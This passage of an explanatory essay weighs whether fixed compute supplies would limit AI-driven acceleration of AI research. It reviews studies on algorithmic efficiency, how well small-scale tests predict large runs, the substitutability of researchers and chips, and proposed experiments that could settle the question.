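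That conclusion depends on counting every innovation equally. The half that used the most compute may account for most of the value, and Barnett leaves measuring each innovation's value to future work. His totals also leave out failed experiments and the later, larger tests that convinced developers to adopt a method. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would have used it more carefully, so the innovations needed less compute than was used to develop them.

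The compute needed to develop new algorithms has also risen, by about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount. If that continues, the typical innovation of this kind will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and capping compute at today's levels would rule out many more of them. But the compute used to train the leading models has grown faster, by four- to fivefold a year, so published experiments have become smaller relative to the models that use their results. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that new algorithms must be tested at nearly full scale.

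### Do small tests predict large runs?

Tests on small models can miss the benefit of a method that helps only in large ones. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimated that the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture-of-experts networks reduced it by a factor of 7 to 11. Rotary position encoding and layer normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside a network), which they class as compute-independent, each reduced it by a factor of about 1.7.

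They tested some of these methods by training copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The baseline used none of the methods. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the baseline to reach the same loss.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
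| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing parts of the calculation | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two compute-dependent methods made the small model worse but did almost no harm to the larger one. A researcher who had tried them only at 50 million parameters would probably have dropped them. Neither method beat the baseline at either size, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would help in still larger models.

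The compute-independent methods also did not fit their definition, as their combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues quote the higher number in their summary. They stopped each run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of the usual training for the full-size model, so the gains could also change with longer training. The classification is open to dispute, since Sanderson and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives it the same twofold gain at every scale.

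The transformer's inventors needed little compute to discover it, even though its lead over the LSTM grows with compute. Other improvements could be missed without large training runs. The rule for balancing network size against the amount of training text saves little or no compute in small runs, so researchers limited to small runs would have had no reason to look for it.

Tests therefore don't need to be nearly full size, but they do need to be large enough for the effect to appear, or there must be enough of them to show a trend across sizes. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would be unable to detect or use any improvement that appears only in runs larger than those chips can do, until more chips arrived.

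### Can researchers replace chips?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, to measure how readily buyers replace one input with another when relative prices change. Suppose wages double while the price of compute stays the same. If σ is 0, an AI company keeps the same amount of compute per researcher, as a bus company keeps one driver per bus whatever drivers cost. If σ is 1, it uses twice as much compute per researcher. If σ is 2.58, it uses six times as much.

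The same number determines what happens when the amount of one input is fixed. A common formula for research output *R*, with compute *K* and research labour *L* equally important, is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The table keeps compute at 1 and increases labour. Each entry is the speed of progress as a multiple of the starting speed.

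| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 5.3 | 15 | 100 | 3,200 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is below 1, labour and chips are complements, and adding labour can speed up progress only to a limit. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips.

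Studies of American manufacturing have estimated σ between labour and machinery at about 0.7. Epoch AI used that figure to argue that an acceleration driven only by software would soon end. In the table, a σ of 0.7 corresponds to a maximum speed a little under six times the starting speed.

### One set of data, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected wages, staff numbers, GPU rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Then they estimated how much compute per researcher changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

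The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58. As compute became much cheaper, the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, as expected if the two are substitutes.

In a second version, they counted experiments the size of the company's largest training runs instead of raw compute. Training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so each full-size experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Yet the share of spending on experiments rose. People spend a larger share on something whose relative price is rising only if they cannot easily replace it. The estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. In this version, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

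The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went to experiments that year, which suggests a very different ratio. Assuming a fixed ratio also makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

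The first estimate is also sensitive to the data and method. It fell to 1.49 with only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. The paper describes the results of all these checks as similar to the original ones, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make the inputs complements rather than substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what each answer implies for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster. In their model, the quality of algorithms *A* improves at the rate

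$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

where *R* is research output as in the formula above, θ is a constant, φ describes whether earlier discoveries make the next ones easier or harder, and λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. They assume that AI can do everything a human researcher does, so better algorithms mean more AI researchers on the same chips.

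If σ is above 1, research output grows along with the number of AI researchers, and an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu cite a review that found this possible, though the evidence was mixed. If σ is below 1, research output hits its ceiling, and an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible because it would mean human researchers could have caused an explosion without any help from AI.

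### The case for fast progress on the same chips

The strongest reply is that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs in the formula double, so research output doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, bases part of its argument on this effect.

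The reply fails if experiments must use models as capable as the best ones. A better method improves the largest model as well as the experimental ones, so the same computing power allows no more experiments at the new frontier than it did at the old one.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that frontier-size experiments have not been the bottleneck for algorithmic progress. Over the past ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. The weak point in this argument is how researchers measure algorithmic progress. If much of the measured gain comes from methods that help more at larger scale, growing compute could have kept the measured rate steady even while invention slowed.

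Forethought also objects to borrowing σ from manufacturing. The manufacturing studies compare factories whose ratios of workers to machines differ by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many thousands. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become cleverer and faster. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but factories have no obvious equivalent of this effect.

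With abundant AI labour, a laboratory could end unsuccessful experiments early, design each one more carefully, learn more from small ones and optimise all its software. Forethought therefore thinks a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible, and puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. In the table, these two values give similar results until labour has grown more than a hundredfold. On this view, a chip shortage would do little to stop an explosion early on but might stop it later. Forethought gives a 10 to 40% chance that algorithms could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year without new hardware. The estimate rests mostly on judgement and conversations with researchers.

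Researchers might also have found methods that need large scale because they were looking for such methods. While compute was growing, a method that helped only small training runs had little commercial value. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems with a fixed supply of chips might instead find methods that get more and more out of small runs, as universities already do to some extent.

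### The case that chips would hold progress back

Frontier AI has not yet gone several years without growth in computing power. All estimates of yearly algorithmic progress come from a period when training compute grew several-fold a year. If most of the measured progress came from improvements that depend on scale, the same rate should not be expected to continue without compute growth.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with a formula in which an AI system's capability is

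$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 does nothing until compute grows as well. Real methods are unlikely to have such a sharp limit.

A fixed stock of chips would also remove a source of easy discoveries. Each time hardware grew, researchers could look for methods that worked only at the new scale, where nobody had looked before. Tom Davidson of Forethought, who defends the possibility of an explosion, lowered his estimate of the returns to research for this reason.

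Compute growth also contributes directly to progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that about half of recent AI progress came from using more compute in development. If that is right, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now to keep AI progress at its present speed once compute stopped growing.

AI labour may run into limits of its own. If AI helps with only some parts of training, Amdahl's law limits the total gain. Some parts are also near their maximum speed. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast.

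METR found signs of such limits in July 2026, in an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe. It compared spending on AI agents with spending on people to speed up NanoGPT training on fixed hardware. METR estimated from interviews with contributors that human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but stopped making much progress after a few thousand dollars per run, including GPU time for experiments. The result comes from a single run on a program that many people had already optimised, so it may not indicate much about what agents could achieve on a new problem. It does suggest that running more of these agents for longer brings quickly diminishing returns.

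### Is the feedback loop strong enough in 2026?

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a way to decide whether AI could already keep speeding up its own development with a fixed number of people and chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their estimate follows a chain of three steps:

1. Research effort, counting both people and compute, has recently grown about threefold a year, and so has the efficiency of algorithms. Tripling the effort therefore roughly triples the efficiency.
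2. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms should add about 7 points, the same as tripling training compute.
3. To keep the loop going, those 7 points have to triple research effort again. That takes about 15% more effective research effort for each point.

The evidence is weakest for the last step. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that its Claude models had made them four times as productive. The model they were using scored 16 points higher than the one from early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit, so productivity rose about 9% per point. At that rate, 7 points would raise research effort less than twofold instead of threefold, and each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate,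 which would make the loop even weaker.

The 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, the threshold is about 18%. With Epoch AI's guess of a factor of 10 a year, it falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But recent research effort may have grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

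The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI systems changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation also assumes that better algorithms are worth as much as extra compute at every scale, but evidence that some improvements depend on scale contradicts this.

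*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) concentrates on tasks that only people can do. In its model, better technology lets the same chips do more AI research work and reduces the share of tasks that need a human. The tasks are complements, so more AI labour on some of them cannot make up for a shortage of people on the others. If people had to do a tenth of the work themselves and AI did the rest instantly, research would speed up at most tenfold. The paper leaves the shortage of compute for experiments to future research, so its model can't show whether chips would limit research more than people would.

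### If compute growth slows

Growth in computing power is more likely to slow than to stop completely. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the effect on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half of the time. They assume that compute for experiments is the only input limiting algorithmic progress. After a short adjustment, this gives

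$$\text{growth of algorithms} = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \text{growth of compute for experiments}$$

where λ is the return to extra experiments and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute stops growing, algorithms continue to improve, but at a rate that falls towards zero. Slower compute growth therefore reduces both sources of progress at once, and halving it halves the growth of the time horizon.

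They applied this to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete one-month tasks half of the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the wait falls in the period of slow growth. Since 2024, the length of tasks AI systems can complete has doubled faster than every seven months, the rate they used, so the dates are probably too late, but a slowdown would still cause a delay in their model.

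Whitfill and colleagues checked their model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, within which only training compute changed. The time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test the assumption that algorithms can't advance without more experiments. Their forecast rules out a software-only acceleration by assumption, so it can't be evidence against one.

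### What would decide between the positions

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are too unreliable to settle the dispute, and that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper version would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

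They would learn very little from doubling the number of researchers, however. In the table above, doubling speeds up progress by a factor of 1.33 if chips are a severe bottleneck and 1.47 if researchers can easily replace chips, a difference too small for any survey to detect. With 100 times the labour, the factors are 2 and 35. No company can increase its research labour that much by hiring people, but it can do so by running AI researchers.

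A laboratory could settle the question by increasing its AI research labour about a hundredfold, keeping its compute for experiments fixed, and measuring how quickly the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell. If the rate of decline no more than doubled, a lack of chips would be holding progress back. If it rose tenfold or more and stayed there, the case for a software-only acceleration would be much stronger. The laboratory would also have to check the new methods in a full-size training run, since gains in small tests might disappear at that scale.

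OpenAI's 100-fold rise in internal coding use may be close to such an experiment, but the company's compute for experiments was probably growing at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures for how much any AI company spends on running AI researchers, and ask companies to release those figures.
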